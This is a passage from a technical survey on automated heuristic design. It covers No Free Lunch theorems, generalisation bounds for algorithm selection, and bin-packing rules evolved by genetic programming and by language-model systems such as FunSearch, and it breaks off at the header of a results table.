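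The eight stock patterns are closed, but the functions that the designer faces are not, because there are too few test problems. On the pattern 001, the four rules that ring a and b fail, and the other eight succeed. A closed set containing this function must contain every way of distributing four failures among 12 rules, and there are 495 ways. But the eight patterns give only 255 different sets of patterns to test on. The shortage is worse when scores can take more values. If the heuristics have ten different scores on some test, closure requires at least 10! = 3,628,800 functions.

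A designer can use this when searching for a rule that works on one unknown pattern. If the rule that rings a and then b has failed, the rule that rings b and then a will fail too, so the designer should next test a rule that includes c. A designer who does so finds a working rule within two tests on seven of the eight patterns, while one who tries b and then a succeeds on only six. In larger spaces, too, many different programs behave identically. *Beyond No Free Lunch* uses the same fact in its proof about repeated evaluations: if some points must always share a value, the set of functions is not closed, unless all the functions are constant.

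In a companion paper, *Free lunches for function and program induction*, Poli, Graff and McPhee (2009) consider symbolic regression, the search for a formula that fits a set of data points. They report a free lunch for a variety of practical problems, though they describe the conditions for one in symbolic regression as extremely restrictive. Two formulas with nearly the same outputs must have nearly the same error on any data, so errors cannot be freely rearranged among formulas.

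How much this helps depends on what the heuristic is for. Burke and colleagues distinguish disposable heuristics, which are used on a single set of problems, from reusable ones, which have to work on problems the designer has not seen. Only success on the test problems matters for a disposable heuristic, and Poli and Graff's result applies directly. That success is not enough for a reusable heuristic, because all 12 calling rules still score 0.75 on new patterns from the uniform class, however the designer chose among them.

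Poli and Graff also draw what they call philosophical consequences for computer scientists who try to discover new search algorithms. Their argument depends on the number of test problems, not on who proposes the candidates, so it applies to both researchers and programs that use a benchmark. If all ways of searching for algorithms performed equally well, methodical research would be no better than trying algorithms at random. Poli and Graff remove this objection for both people and programs, but they don't show that either searches better than the other.

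### The search for a search

In *The Search for a Search*, Dembski and Marks (2010) conclude, much more pessimistically, that finding a good search is harder than the original search. Dembski was a fellow of the Discovery Institute, which promotes intelligent design, and Marks is an engineer at Baylor University. They have also applied theorems of this kind to evolution.

They treat a search as a probability distribution over guesses. If a blind guess hits the target with probability p and the search hits it with probability q, the search has log₂(q/p) bits of *active information*. In one of their examples, the target is one of 16 squares, so p = 1/16. A search makes half its guesses evenly among the four squares at the right and the other half evenly among the bottom twelve. If the target is in the lower right corner, the search hits it with probability 1/6 and has 1.41 bits of active information.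 If the target is in the lower left corner, the probability is 1/24 and the active information is −0.59 bits.

In their first theorem, Dembski and Marks prove that active information, averaged over equally likely targets, is negative for every search that doesn't treat all the targets alike. They wrongly infer that such a search performs worse on average than blind search. *On a Remark by Robert J. Marks and William A. Dembski* (2012), a blog post, proves that K different guesses among N equally likely places succeed with probability K/N under any strategy.

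The discrepancy comes from the logarithm. With only two squares, a search that picks the first with probability 3/4 has 0.58 bits of active information if the target is in that square and −1 bit if it isn't, which averages to −0.21. But its average probability of success is 1/2, the same as blind guessing. The blog post goes too far in concluding that the theorem is false. The inequality is correct, but it requires targets that don't overlap. As the post points out, this condition fails when a search makes several guesses, because one sequence of guesses can hit more than one target.

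The second theorem concerns the design of a search. Suppose a designer picks a search at random from all probability distributions over the 16 squares. The chance of picking one that hits the target with probability at least q is (1 − q)¹⁵. For q = 1/2 this is 1 in 32,768, whereas a blind guess at the target succeeds 1 time in 16. In general, the logarithm of the odds against finding a search grows exponentially with the active information required.

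This calculation holds for a designer who draws once, uniformly and without testing anything. Dembski and Marks justify the uniform draw by Bernoulli's principle of insufficient reason, which assigns equal probabilities when nothing is known. Real designers start from a restricted space of rules, test many of them and build on the better ones. The theorem's model leaves this out, and according to the blog post, a fixed distribution over guesses cannot represent feedback from a fitness function. In the town with the shared wholesaler, eight of the 12 rules are as good as any rule can be, so even a blind draw from the 12 picks one of them two times in three.

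Dembski and Marks concede that information introduced at any level improves the search at the level below, and they say that programmers typically supply it. Test instances are another source of this information, as in the example of the town with the shared wholesaler.

A similar disagreement followed a later paper by Dembski, Ewert and Marks. The Panda's Thumb's *Why ID Advocates Downplay Our Disagreement With Them* (2015) accepts the theorems but disputes their implications. The critics had shown in a simple model that organisms whose genotypes affect their fitness reach higher fitness much more effectively by reproducing than by random guessing. The model takes the relation between genotype and fitness as given, as a heuristic designer does with the problem class.

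García-Martínez and colleagues cite Dembski and Marks as proof that hyper-heuristics cannot overcome the No Free Lunch theorems. This claim is correct wherever the theorems apply, but it can be shown without Dembski and Marks. A hyper-heuristic that works on a single instance chooses each new point based on the values found so far, so it is an algorithm in Wolpert and Macready's sense. On a closed set, it therefore ties with every other algorithm that doesn't repeat evaluations.

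This is compatible with Poli and Graff's result, because they count how many heuristics are tested, while the original theorem is about the number of points evaluated. The designer who found a working rule on seven patterns had to ring all three pharmacies, while the designer who succeeded on six never rang pharmacy c. The advantage disappears when we count distinct calls. The theorems do not limit hyper-heuristics on problem classes that are not closed, such as most of those that García-Martínez and colleagues tested.

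### Packing rules are not black-box searches

Much of the evidence about machine-designed heuristics comes from *online bin packing*, which means placing items of different sizes into bins of fixed capacity, one at a time, without knowing what comes next. The usual human-designed comparison is *best-fit*, which puts each item into the fullest bin with room for it. Burke and colleagues describe how alternatives can be produced by *genetic programming*, which keeps a population of programs, scores each one, and makes new programs by altering and recombining the better ones. In the packing work, each program is a formula that scores a bin. The formulas initially used the item's size and the bin's capacity and fullness, and later only the item's size and the space left in the bin.

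A black-box search for a packing would try a complete assignment of items to bins, measure its quality, and then try another. A packing rule uses the sizes of the items to build a single assignment and never evaluates a second one. The theorems therefore don't require packing rules to perform equally well, even on average over every possible list. For example, there are 100 possible lists of two items with whole-number sizes from 1 to 10. If each bin has capacity 10, a rule that opens a new bin for every item always uses two bins. Best-fit uses one bin for the 45 lists whose sizes add up to 10 or less and two for the rest, so it averages 1.55 bins, with no losses on other lists to offset its gains.

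Packing results can therefore neither confirm nor refute the No Free Lunch theorems. Burke and colleagues report that a rule evolved on a narrow class of lists does better on that class than a rule evolved on a broader one, but that the rule evolved on the broader class is more robust. This is an empirical finding about packing formulas, not an instance of the theorems, and a rule that beat best-fit on every list would not contradict any theorem. Packing experiments can show how far a rule's advantage extends beyond its *design class*, the problem class that supplied the instances used to design it.

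The program that evolves the formulas is much closer to a black-box search, because its only information about each formula is the formula's score. But people decide which formulas it can find. In one version of the packing experiments, each item went into the first bin to which the formula gave a positive score. The program could then express first-fit, which uses the first bin with enough room, but not best-fit. In another version, the item went into the bin with the highest score, and the program could express best-fit but not first-fit.

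Burke and colleagues write that a designer who borrows ideas from human-designed heuristics can guarantee results at least as good as those heuristics produce. This requires a framework that can express the human-designed heuristic and a search that keeps it among the candidates. Even then, the guarantee covers only the instances used for the comparison.

### How many instances a designer needs

A designer measures each rule's average performance on a sample of instances, not on the whole class. Burke and colleagues describe a program by Fukunaga that evolves rules for satisfiability problems, in which the task is to find true or false values that make a logical formula true. The program first tested each candidate rule on 200 small instances, then tested the rules that solved more than 130 of them on 400 larger ones. A larger sample is likely to bring a rule's observed average closer to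 its average on the whole class.

Suppose that scores lie between 0 and 1 and that the designer has m independent instances from the class. For one rule chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the observed mean is off by ε or more to $2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$. With N candidate rules, the probability that this happens to at least one of them is at most N times as large. Setting that total equal to δ and solving for ε gives

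$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

With probability at least 1 − δ, every one of the N observed means lies within ε of the true mean. For δ = 0.05, the formula gives the following values.

| Candidate rules | ε with 5 instances | ε with 1,000 instances | Instances needed for ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.043 | about 18,400 |
| 1 million | 1.32 | 0.094 | about 87,500 |
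| 1 trillion | 1.77 | 0.125 | about 156,600 |

With a million candidates, the bound for five instances is uninformative because it exceeds 1, the largest possible error for a score between 0 and 1. For the 400 larger instances in the satisfiability example, a million candidates would give an ε of about 0.15. The number of instances matters much more than the number of candidates, because the bound depends only on the logarithm of the number of candidates. Going from a million candidates to a trillion less than doubles the number of instances needed for the same ε.

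If the designer picks the rule with the best observed mean, that rule's true mean is at most 2ε below the best candidate's, because the observed means may overestimate the chosen rule by up to ε and underestimate the best one by up to ε. With a million candidates and 1,000 instances, this gap could be as large as 0.19.

N has to include every rule the designer could have produced, not only those it tested, because earlier scores influence which rules it tries next. For a program that writes other programs, N is enormous. If the rules can be up to 600 bits long, about 21,000 instances are needed for an ε of 0.1. The designer can avoid needing so many by finishing the rule first and then testing it once on fresh instances. The first row of the table then applies, however many rules the designer tried.

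Far fewer training instances can be enough when each one is long. Hoeffding's inequality allows for scores that vary as much as coin flips, but in a list of 5,000 independent items, the random variation in item sizes largely averages out. Suppose that the score is the number of bins used per item, and that changing the size of one item never changes the number of bins by more than one. A related result, McDiarmid's inequality, then lets the designer replace m in the formula with the total number of items across all lists. Five lists of 5,000 items count as 25,000 observations, and ε for a million candidates falls from 1.32 to 0.019. The handful of training instances used by FunSearch, a system in which a language model writes packing rules, may therefore be enough.

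Both conditions can fail. Under some rules, a slightly larger item early in the list could change where every later item goes. The items may also not be independent. If each list contains one customer's orders for a day, and customers order very different things, five long lists may amount to little more than five observations.

### Families with infinitely many rules

The formula above is useless when a rule has a parameter that can take any value in a range, because N is then infinite. Gupta and Roughgarden (2015), in *A PAC Approach to Application-Specific Algorithm Selection*, showed that the number of instances needed can still be modest. They treated the choice of an algorithm as a learning problem. The designer receives independent instances from one unknown distribution and must find an algorithm that performs almost as well on that distribution as the best in the family.

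One example is the knapsack problem, in which each item has a value v and a size s, and the goal is to pack the greatest total value into a limited space. A greedy rule packs items in order of the score v/s^ρ, skipping any that no longer fit. With ρ = 0 the score is the item's value, and with ρ = 1 it is the value per unit of size. There are infinitely many choices of ρ, but many produce the same packing. An item with value 6 and size 3 ranks ahead of one with value 4 and size 2 when ρ is below 1, and behind it when ρ is above 1. Between such crossing points, the ranking and the packing stay the same.

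Gupta and Roughgarden use this to bound the *pseudo-dimension* of the family, which takes the place of log₂ N:

1. Set a threshold score for each of s instances. The pseudo-dimension is the largest s for which, with suitable instances and thresholds, the family contains a rule for every combination of instances on which the score should exceed the threshold. There are 2ˢ combinations.
2. If each instance has n items, the s instances have sn items in total, which makes at most (sn)² pairs to compare. Each pair changes order at no more than one value of ρ.
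3. These values divide the range of ρ into at most (sn)² + 1 intervals, and all the rules within one interval behave identically on all s instances.
4. The family can therefore produce all 2ˢ combinations only if 2ˢ is at most (sn)² + 1.

With 100 items per instance, the largest s that satisfies this is 22, so the infinite family is no harder to learn from than a finite one of about four million rules. With 1,000 items the limit is only 29. In general, if scores lie between 0 and H and the pseudo-dimension is d, then

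$$m \ge c\left(\frac{H}{\varepsilon}\right)^2\left(d + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

instances are enough to bring every observed mean within ε of the true mean with probability at least 1 − δ, where c is a constant. The intervals also make the search practical, since the designer only has to test one value of ρ from each. An evenly spaced grid would be less safe, because two rules with almost the same ρ can produce completely different packings. Gupta and Roughgarden prove similar bounds for some local search methods, and they obtain a larger one for a family of sorting algorithms.

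Gupta and Roughgarden also apply their results to an auction that the US communications regulator was running in 2016 to buy back broadcasting licences and resell them for wireless broadband. A greedy rule determined the order in which stations left the buyback. The rule had to balance each station's value against the number of other stations it would interfere with, and no formula for doing so was obviously best. The organisers had chosen a formula by trial and error on synthetic instances they thought were representative. Gupta and Roughgarden's bounds offer a justification after the fact for this kind of trial and error, provided that the rules are simple enough and the instances really are representative.

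Balcan, Kingsford and colleagues (2019), in *How much data is sufficient to learn high-performing algorithms*, extended such guarantees to a much wider range of algorithms, including methods for aligning biological sequences and voting mechanisms. They look at how performance on one fixed instance changes with the parameters. For many algorithms, boundaries divide the possible parameter settings into regions, and within each region performance is constant or changes in a simple way. For the knapsack rule the boundaries are the crossing points, at most 4,950 of them with 100 items. With m instances and at most k boundaries for each, the gap between observed and true means is at most

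$$\tilde{O}\left(H\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\left(\mathrm{Pdim}(\mathcal{F}^*) + \mathrm{VCdim}(\mathcal{G}^*)\ln k + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)}\right).$$

The first term in the inner brackets measures how complicated the performance is within the regions, and the second measures how complicated the boundaries are. The symbol Õ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. Because k appears only in a logarithm, performance can jump at thousands of parameter values without requiring a huge sample.

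Balcan and colleagues point out that their guarantee applies whether someone tunes the parameters by hand or with a program, because the bound holds for all parameter settings at once. The finite bound also gives a person and a program the same guarantee if they choose from the same rules using the same instances. In practice a program may choose from a far larger set of rules, which weakens its guarantee. But that set is at least known, whereas it is hard to list all the rules a person might have thought of. Neither has a guarantee if the designer's ideas already depend on the test instances, for example because those instances were part of a published benchmark.

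A cautious designer can also add the algorithm with the best known worst-case performance to the candidates. Balcan and colleagues note that this addition doesn't increase their sample bounds.

### When the problems change

These guarantees apply only to the distribution that supplied the instances. If the rule is used on a different one, how much its mean score can change depends on how far apart the two distributions are. The *total variation distance* t between distributions P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. For a finite set of instances, it equals half the sum of |P(x) − Q(x)| over all instances x.

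If scores lie between 0 and 1, the mean score can change by at most t. The change is the sum over all x of (Q(x) − P(x)) times the score on x. This sum is largest when the score is 1 wherever Q is larger than P and 0 everywhere else, and it then equals t.

For example, a and b share a wholesaler in the first pharmacy town, and a and c share one in the second. The probabilities of 001 and 010 each differ by 0.25 between the towns, and those of 101 and 110 each differ by 0.10, so t = 0.70/2 = 0.35. The branching order falls from 0.80 in the first town to 0.55 in the second, a loss of 0.25, which is within the bound.

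Comparisons between rules are more fragile because one rule's mean can fall by t while the other's rises by t, changing the difference between them by up to 2t. The branching order leads the fixed order by 0.25 in one town and trails it by 0.25 in the other. The bound guarantees that the better rule will stay ahead only if t is less than half its lead. If a new packing rule beats best-fit by one percentage point, t has to be below 0.005.

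This condition is almost impossible to meet for long lists. Suppose each item in the new class has a 1% chance of being a size that never occurred in the design class. A list of 1,000 items then contains at least one new size with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.99996, which is also the distance between the two distributions. The bound therefore allows the mean score to change by almost its entire range, even though only about ten items in each list have new sizes.

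If each changed item affects the total by at most one bin, however, the mean number of bins can change by at most ten, or 0.01 per item. A rule whose output changes little when one item changes is therefore safer when the items change slightly, and easier to evaluate from a few long lists. A designer who knows only the rule's average score on the design class cannot tell whether it has this property.

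If a rule's observed mean is within ε of its true mean on the design class, its true mean on the new class can be up to ε + t lower than the observed one. More instances from the design class reduce ε but not t. Estimating the loss from the change requires instances from the new class, or some knowledge of how the process that generates the problems has changed.

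## Packing rules evolved by genetic programming

Edmund Burke, Matthew Hyde and colleagues at the University of Nottingham evolved packing rules by genetic programming and tested them inside and outside their design classes. They published the work between 2006 and 2012. Hyde's doctoral thesis, *A Genetic Programming Hyper-Heuristic Approach to Automated Packing* (2010), describes most of the experiments in detail.

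### First-fit and best-fit

First-fit puts each item in the earliest-opened bin with enough room for it, and best-fit puts it in the fullest bin with enough room. Both open a new bin only if the item fits in no open bin.

Suppose each bin holds 10 units. Brackets show which items share a bin.

| Items in order of arrival | First-fit | Best-fit |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 6, 4, 5 | (5, 4) (6) (5): three bins | (5, 5) (6, 4): two bins |
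| 5, 6, 3, 4, 2 | (5, 3, 2) (6, 4): two bins | (5, 4) (6, 3) (2): three bins |

In the first list, best-fit fills the second bin exactly with the 4, which leaves room for the last 5. In the second list, the same preference for full bins leaves two gaps of one unit, and the 2 fits in neither. Hyde ran both rules on 20 lists of 120 items. Best-fit used fewer bins on eight of them and first-fit on two, and they tied on the other ten.

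### How the program evolves a rule

Each candidate rule is a formula stored as a tree. The leaves are the current item's size S, the bin's fullness F and the bin's capacity C. The inner nodes combine these values by addition, subtraction, multiplication, division or a "less than or equal to" test, which returns 1 if true and −1 if false. For example, the tree for C − (F + S) has a subtraction at the top, and its value is the space that would remain in the bin after the item was added.

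A run in Hyde's first experiments had four steps:

1. The program generates 1,000 random formulas.
2. Each formula packs the training lists and receives a fitness value for the result.
3. The program builds a new generation of 1,000, choosing fitter formulas more often as parents. It produces 90% of the new formulas by crossover and copies the other 10% unchanged.
4. After 50 generations, it returns the best formula it has found.

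Crossover picks a random node in each of two parents and swaps the branches below. If F ≤ (C − S) and C − (S + F) swap their bracketed branches, the children are F ≤ (S + F) and C − (C − S). Both parents are sensible rules, but both children give a positive value for every bin, so they would put every item into the first one. Mutation, which Hyde added only in later experiments, replaces a branch with a randomly generated one.

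Nothing in the program prevents a formula from overfilling a bin. An illegal packing simply gets a fitness of 1,000, where lower is better. For a legal packing with n bins, where Fᵢ is the final fullness of bin i, the fitness is

$$1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{F_i}{C}\right)^2.$$

Hyde also tried a simpler measure based on the number of bins, but it does little to guide the search because it gives many different formulas the same value. The squares distinguish between packings that use the same number of bins. With a capacity of 10, two bins filled to 10 and 2 have a fitness of 0.48, while two bins each filled to 6 have 0.64. The first packing is better because all its free space is in one bin, where a large item could still fit.

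### Rediscovering first-fit

In the earliest experiments, each item went into the first bin with a positive score. *Evolving Bin Packing Heuristics with Genetic Programming* (Burke, Hyde and Kendall, 2006) reported that the best evolved programs behaved like first-fit. One formula in Hyde's thesis, F ≤ (C − S), is exactly first-fit.

Hyde evolved 20 rules on 20 lists with item sizes from 20 to 100 and a bin capacity of 150. The rules used 1,043.7 bins on average to pack all 20 of these training lists, compared with 1,044 for first-fit and 1,038 for best-fit. Rules evolved for one list at a time beat best-fit on five lists and lost on six. Removing the "less than or equal to" test helped slightly, and one rule evolved on all 20 lists then beat first-fit by a statistically significant margin.

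The program learned from scores alone that an item must fit into its bin. But this is weak evidence that it can match human designers, because people had already supplied most of first-fit. They specified that the program visits the bins in order and stops at the first acceptable one, so the formula only had to test whether the item fits.

Some of the winning formulas also differed from first-fit in ways that did not show up on the training lists. One formula, C − (F + S), equals zero when an item fits exactly, but a bin needs a positive score to receive the item, so the rule never allows an exact fit. Hyde suggests that exact fits were too rare in the training lists to affect the number of bins. If every item were half the size of a bin, the rule would use twice as many bins as first-fit. Another run produced a formula equivalent to C/(C − F − S), which allows exact fits because division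 by zero was defined to return 1, a convention intended only to prevent errors.

### A jack-of-all-trades or a master of one

Burke, Hyde and colleagues (2007) argue in *Automatic heuristic generation with genetic programming* that a rule's performance over all packing problems matters only to a user whose problems are representative of all of them. Most users pack items from one distribution, so the researchers compared rules evolved on a wide range of item sizes (jacks-of-all-trades) with rules evolved on a narrow range (masters of one).

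In these experiments, each item went into the bin with the highest score, and an empty bin was always available. C/(C − F − S) is then best-fit, if a zero denominator is treated as 0.5, as it was in Hyde's later experiments. When the 4 arrives in the first list above, the bin with 5 units free scores 10, the bin with 4 units free scores 20 and the empty bin scores 1.7. A bin without enough room gets a negative score, so the empty bin always scores higher.

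Hyde's thesis reports the experiment in full. He defined seven classes by item size, all with a bin capacity of 150. The widest, 10–89, contains 10–49 and 50–89, and each of those contains two narrower classes. For each class he generated 20 training lists and 20 test lists of 120 items and ran the program 50 times, which gave 350 rules in total. The table shows how the 50 rules evolved for each class performed on that class's test lists. The last two columns compare their average with the average for rules evolved on wider classes, using the same test lists.

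| Design class | Rules better than best-fit | No significant difference | Worse than best-fit | Compared with rules from 10–49 or 50–89 | Compared with rules from 10–89 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–89 | 0 | 48 | 2 | – | – |
| 10–49 | 0 | 50 | 0 | – | better |
| 50–89 | 0 | 49 | 1 | – | same |
| 10–29 | 5 | 45 | 0 | better | better |
| 30–49 | 6 | 44 | 0 | same | better |
| 50–69 | 0 | 29 | 21 | same | worse |
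| 70–89 | 3 | 47 | 0 | better | better |

The evidence that some rules beat best-fit is weak. Hyde tested at the 5% level, so even if all 350 rules were equal to best-fit, about nine could appear significantly better by chance. All 14 rules that did better came from three of the four narrowest classes, which makes chance a less likely explanation. However, the 50 rules in each class packed the same 20 test lists, so a few unusual lists could have favoured many rules at once. Short lists also leave little room for improvement. In the class 10–29, a list would fill 15.6 bins on average if no space were wasted, and best-fit used 16.3.

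The advantage of specialisation is clearer. Rules from the narrower class did better in six of the ten comparisons and tied in three. The exception was 50–69, where rules from the broader class did better. This is also the class in which 21 rules lost to best-fit, which Hyde attributes to best-fit performing particularly well on items between roughly a third and a half of the bin's capacity.

Best-fit is hard to beat on these items because any two items from 50–69 fit into one bin, and three fit only if each is exactly 50. A rule that always pairs items therefore needs at most 60 bins for 120 items, or 1,200 for the 20 lists, and best-fit used 1,198. A specialist could gain almost nothing, and the 21 rules that lost to best-fit must sometimes have left an item alone in a bin when it could have been paired.

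### Outside the design class

None of the 350 rules produced an illegal packing on new lists from the class it was evolved on, but some did on unfamiliar item sizes. Each group evolved on small items (10–49, 10–29 and 30–49) included at least one rule that packed illegally on each of the classes 50–89, 50–69 and 70–89. Rules evolved on large items rarely failed on small ones. Hyde mentions two that did, though his table and text disagree about whether they were evolved on 50–89 or 50–69. The rules evolved on 10–89 packed legally on every class.

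A rule with a hidden fault of this kind is easy to construct, for example by multiplying the best-fit formula by C − 2S. For an item smaller than half a bin, this factor is positive and the same for every bin, so the rule makes the same choices as best-fit. Tests on lists with items from 10 to 49 would therefore never reveal the fault, however many lists were used. For an item larger than half a bin, the factor is negative, which reverses the ranking. If two items of size 80 arrive, the second scores 150 in the bin that already holds the first and −21 in the empty bin, so the rule puts 160 units into a bin of capacity 150.

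Considering only bins with enough room, as Burke's group did for packing in two and three dimensions, prevents illegal packings but not poor ones. Hyde describes a rule evolved on the class 10–89 that used 835 bins on that class's test lists, one more than best-fit. On the class 10–29, the same rule gave every item its own bin and used 2,400 bins, while best-fit used 326.

The rule's formula is

$$\frac{2S+F}{S+F}+\frac{C}{\left(\frac{F}{C}\le 2C-F\right)+(C-S-F)}.$$

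For an item of size 20, an empty bin scores 3.15, a bin that already holds another item of size 20 scores 2.85, and a bin filled to 100 scores 6.01. In mixed lists, larger items soon fill some bins enough that small items are placed in them, but if all the items are small, no bin ever gets that full.

Hyde concludes that rules evolved on a wide class can be applied to the narrower classes inside it without failing. His results support this for the legality of the packings but not for their quality. Checking that the sizes in 10–29 all lie within 10–89 would not have revealed the problem, because a problem class is a distribution over whole lists of items. The probability that all 120 items in a list from 10–89 are smaller than 30 is about 10⁻⁷², so during its evolution the rule had never packed anything like the lists it later packed poorly.

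### Much longer lists

Hyde next kept the item sizes at 20 to 100 and varied the length of the lists. He evolved 30 rules on the first 100 items of 20 training lists, 30 on the first 250 items and 30 on all 500. He then tested all 90 rules on 20 new lists of 100,000 items.

The table gives averages per list. *Excess bins* is the percentage by which the number of bins used exceeds a lower bound on the number needed. Here the bound is about 40,000, the expected total size of the items divided by the bin capacity.

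| Rule | Bins used | Bins saved compared with best-fit | Excess bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-fit | 41,746 | – | 4.4% |
| Evolved on 100 items | 41,737 | 10 | 4.3% |
| Evolved on 250 items | 41,352 | 395 | 3.4% |
| Evolved on 500 items | 41,134 | 613 | 2.8% |

The rules evolved on 250 and 500 items did better on average than best-fit on all 20 lists. Those evolved on 100 items did better on 18, and their advantage was tiny but statistically significant. These results are much stronger evidence against best-fit than the 14 winners on short lists.

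One of the rules needed 40,573 bins on average, about 2.8% fewer than best-fit. Because no item is smaller than 20, a gap of 10 or 15 units can never be filled, and this rule avoids leaving such gaps. It puts an item of size 70 into a bin with 70 to 75 units free if there is one. Otherwise it puts the item into a bin with a lot of space rather than one with about 90 units free. Best-fit would use the bin with 90 and leave a gap of 20, which only the smallest possible item could fill. The evolved rule's advantage depends on the smallest item size, so it might disappear in a class with many tiny items.

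Keeping more bins open is a disadvantage at first. The rules evolved on 500 items used more bins than best-fit for roughly the first 200 items, but fewer by the 250th. Those evolved on 250 items began to use fewer after about 125. A half-empty bin is useful only if a well-fitting item arrives before the list ends. Training on short lists therefore favours rules that close bins quickly, even though no formula takes into account how far the packing has progressed.

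List length is therefore part of the design class. Hyde concludes that rules perform better when they evolve on larger instances, which is true for his very long test lists. But for lists of 100 items, best-fit would be better than the rules evolved on 500. The experiment also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from longer lists and how much from more data, since 20 lists of 500 items contain five times as many items as 20 lists of 100. A comparison with rules evolved on 100 lists of 100 items would separate the two effects.

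### One system for 18 data sets

Burke, Hyde and colleagues then evolved rules for packing two-dimensional shapes in *A Genetic Programming Hyper-Heuristic Approach for Evolving Two Dimensional Strip Packing Heuristics*. These rules choose both the next piece and its position. In *Automating the Packing Heuristic Design Process with Genetic Programming* (2012), they used one system, with the same settings throughout, on 18 data sets in one, two and three dimensions. Each data set served as a bin packing problem, a knapsack problem or, in four cases, both, which made 22 comparisons.

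The system built its formulas from four arithmetic operations and eight facts about a piece and a possible position, such as the piece's volume and how much of the surface below it would remain uncovered. All the pieces were available from the start, so this was no longer online packing. For each instance, Burke and colleagues ran the system ten times and compared the average result with the best published result. The evolved rules did better on eight of the 22 comparisons, tied on five and did worse on nine. Their results ranged from 4.3% worse to 13% better.

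These are good results for a system that nobody adjusted between problems, especially since Burke and colleagues compared it with the best published result for each instance where available. But the three largest gains, of 6% to 13%, came on three-dimensional data sets where they had only one earlier paper for comparison. On the largest data set, with 700 instances and results from five earlier papers, the evolved rules were 2.9% worse than the best of them.

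The results show that the design system works on many classes, but not that any single rule does. The system evolved a new rule for every instance, and Burke and colleagues measured each rule only on that instance. Each run tries up to 50,000 formulas, and each formula produces a packing, so the run also searches through up to 50,000 packings of that one instance. Hyde leaves to future work the question of whether one evolved rule could pack well in one, two and three dimensions. Researchers are still working on reuse across problems. For example, *A structure-based genetic programming generation constructive hyper-heuristic with transfer learning* (Scheepers and Pillay, 2026) combines a rule-generating system with transfer learning, in which a program applies what it has learned on one problem to another.

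Someone who evolves a disposable rule for a single instance can inspect the finished packing before loading the container and use a different packing if it is poor. An online rule fixes each item's place as it arrives, so its user has to decide whether to rely on the rule before seeing the result.

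## Packing rules written by language models

Hyde's program built its formulas from a few arithmetic operations he had chosen in advance, whereas a language model can write a packing rule using any operation in an ordinary programming language. Google DeepMind (2023) announced the best-known system of this kind, FunSearch. *Evolution of Heuristics* (Liu, Tong and colleagues, 2024) introduced one that needs much less computation. Both systems produced rules that beat best-fit by a wide margin on their design classes, but best-fit did better than all of these rules on a broad collection of other lists.

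### How FunSearch works

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, which pairs a language model with a program that evaluates its output. The user supplies the evaluation function, a program skeleton and a first version of the part to improve. For packing, the skeleton takes each item as it arrives, finds the bins with enough room and puts the item into the one with the highest score. FunSearch rewrites only the function that scores the bins, starting from best-fit, which scores each bin as the negative of the space that would remain.

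The system then repeats four steps:

1. It picks two earlier programs from a database, favouring short ones with high scores, and puts them into a prompt in order of score.
2. The language model continues the series with a new version of the function.
3. An evaluator packs the training lists with the new function and counts the bins. It discards programs that crash, run too long or produce invalid packings.
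4. The database stores the remaining programs with their scores.

The database holds ten separate populations. Every four hours the system empties the worst five and restarts each from a good program in one of the others, so that the search doesn't settle too early on one idea. The search generated on the order of a million programs to reach its results. The model, Google's Codey, was trained on a large body of code but was not trained further on packing.

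People still made important decisions. The skeleton limits each rule to bins with enough room, so no rule can overfill a bin, whereas some of Hyde's rules did. The researchers also excluded functions that explicitly used the number of bins, because they wanted rules that would work on longer lists.

### Evolution of Heuristics

Liu and colleagues store each rule together with a "thought", a short English description of the idea behind it. They use five prompts to get new rules from the model. One is for a rule as different as possible from several existing ones, and another is for a new rule based on an idea that they share. The other three are for improving a rule, changing its constants and removing unnecessary parts. For packing, they used each prompt 20 times in each of 20 generations, for a total of 2,000 queries to GPT-3.5. Over one run, the best rule's excess on the training lists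 fell from about 4.0% to 0.7%.

Including both the description and the code in the prompts seems to help. In three runs of each version, the rules had an average excess of 2.57% with only code, 2.13% with only descriptions, and 0.66% with both. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the code-only runs varied from 1.25% to 3.53%, but every run with both beat every run with only one.

### What the language model already knows

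Crossover in genetic programming swaps branches at random, even if the resulting formulas make no sense. In *From Hand-Crafted to LLM-Based Variation Operators in Metaheuristics*, Chacón Sartori, Rodríguez-Corominas and Blum (2026) write that a conventional operator follows a hand-designed procedure, whereas a language model draws its proposals from a distribution that depends on the prompt and on regularities learned from text and code. The model's proposals therefore tend to resemble programs that people write. Romera-Paredes and colleagues say that genetic programming lacks this bias and needs hand-tuned mutations.

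*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023) compares FunSearch's language model with random mutations in a search for a certain set of 3,003 vectors. According to the paper's supplement, FunSearch found the full set in two of five runs, within 2.5 million programs. With random mutations instead of the language model, every run fell at least 240 vectors short, even after more than 50 million programs. The researchers had adjusted the mutations by hand so that they could reproduce some of FunSearch's best programs. This is good evidence that the model's prior saves work, although the experiment wasn't about packing.

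Liu and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for rules 10,000 times without feeding any results back. The best rules had an average excess of 2.44% over three trials, well below best-fit's roughly 4%. Feedback reduced the excess to 0.66% with a fifth as many queries.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues doubt that their model makes much use of a problem's context. They see it mainly as a source of varied, syntactically correct programs that occasionally contain an interesting idea. If so, the model's prior is mostly about programs, and information about which item sizes are common must come from the scores on the training lists.

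### Results inside the design class

Later accounts differ on how many lists FunSearch trained on. *Beyond the Hype* (Sim, Renau and Hart, 2025) gives both 5 and 20 for the same rule, but the two numbers belong to different rules. According to the FunSearch supplement, FunSearch trained the rule for uniform item sizes on 20 lists of 120 items. It trained the rule for sizes from a Weibull distribution, which resembles the job sizes in many real scheduling problems, on 5 lists of 5,000 items. The researchers then chose among the evolved rules using a second set of lists, with 20 lists of 250 items for the uniform sizes and 5 of 5,000 for the Weibull sizes.

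FS1 is the best FunSearch rule for uniform item sizes from 20 to 100 and a bin capacity of 150, as in Hyde's experiments. FSW is the best FunSearch rule for Weibull sizes and a capacity of 100. Evolution of Heuristics produced the EoH rule, also using five Weibull lists of 5,000 items. Sim and colleagues reran the rules and found the following percentages of excess bins.

| Test lists | Best-fit | FunSearch rule | EoH |
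|---|---|---|---|
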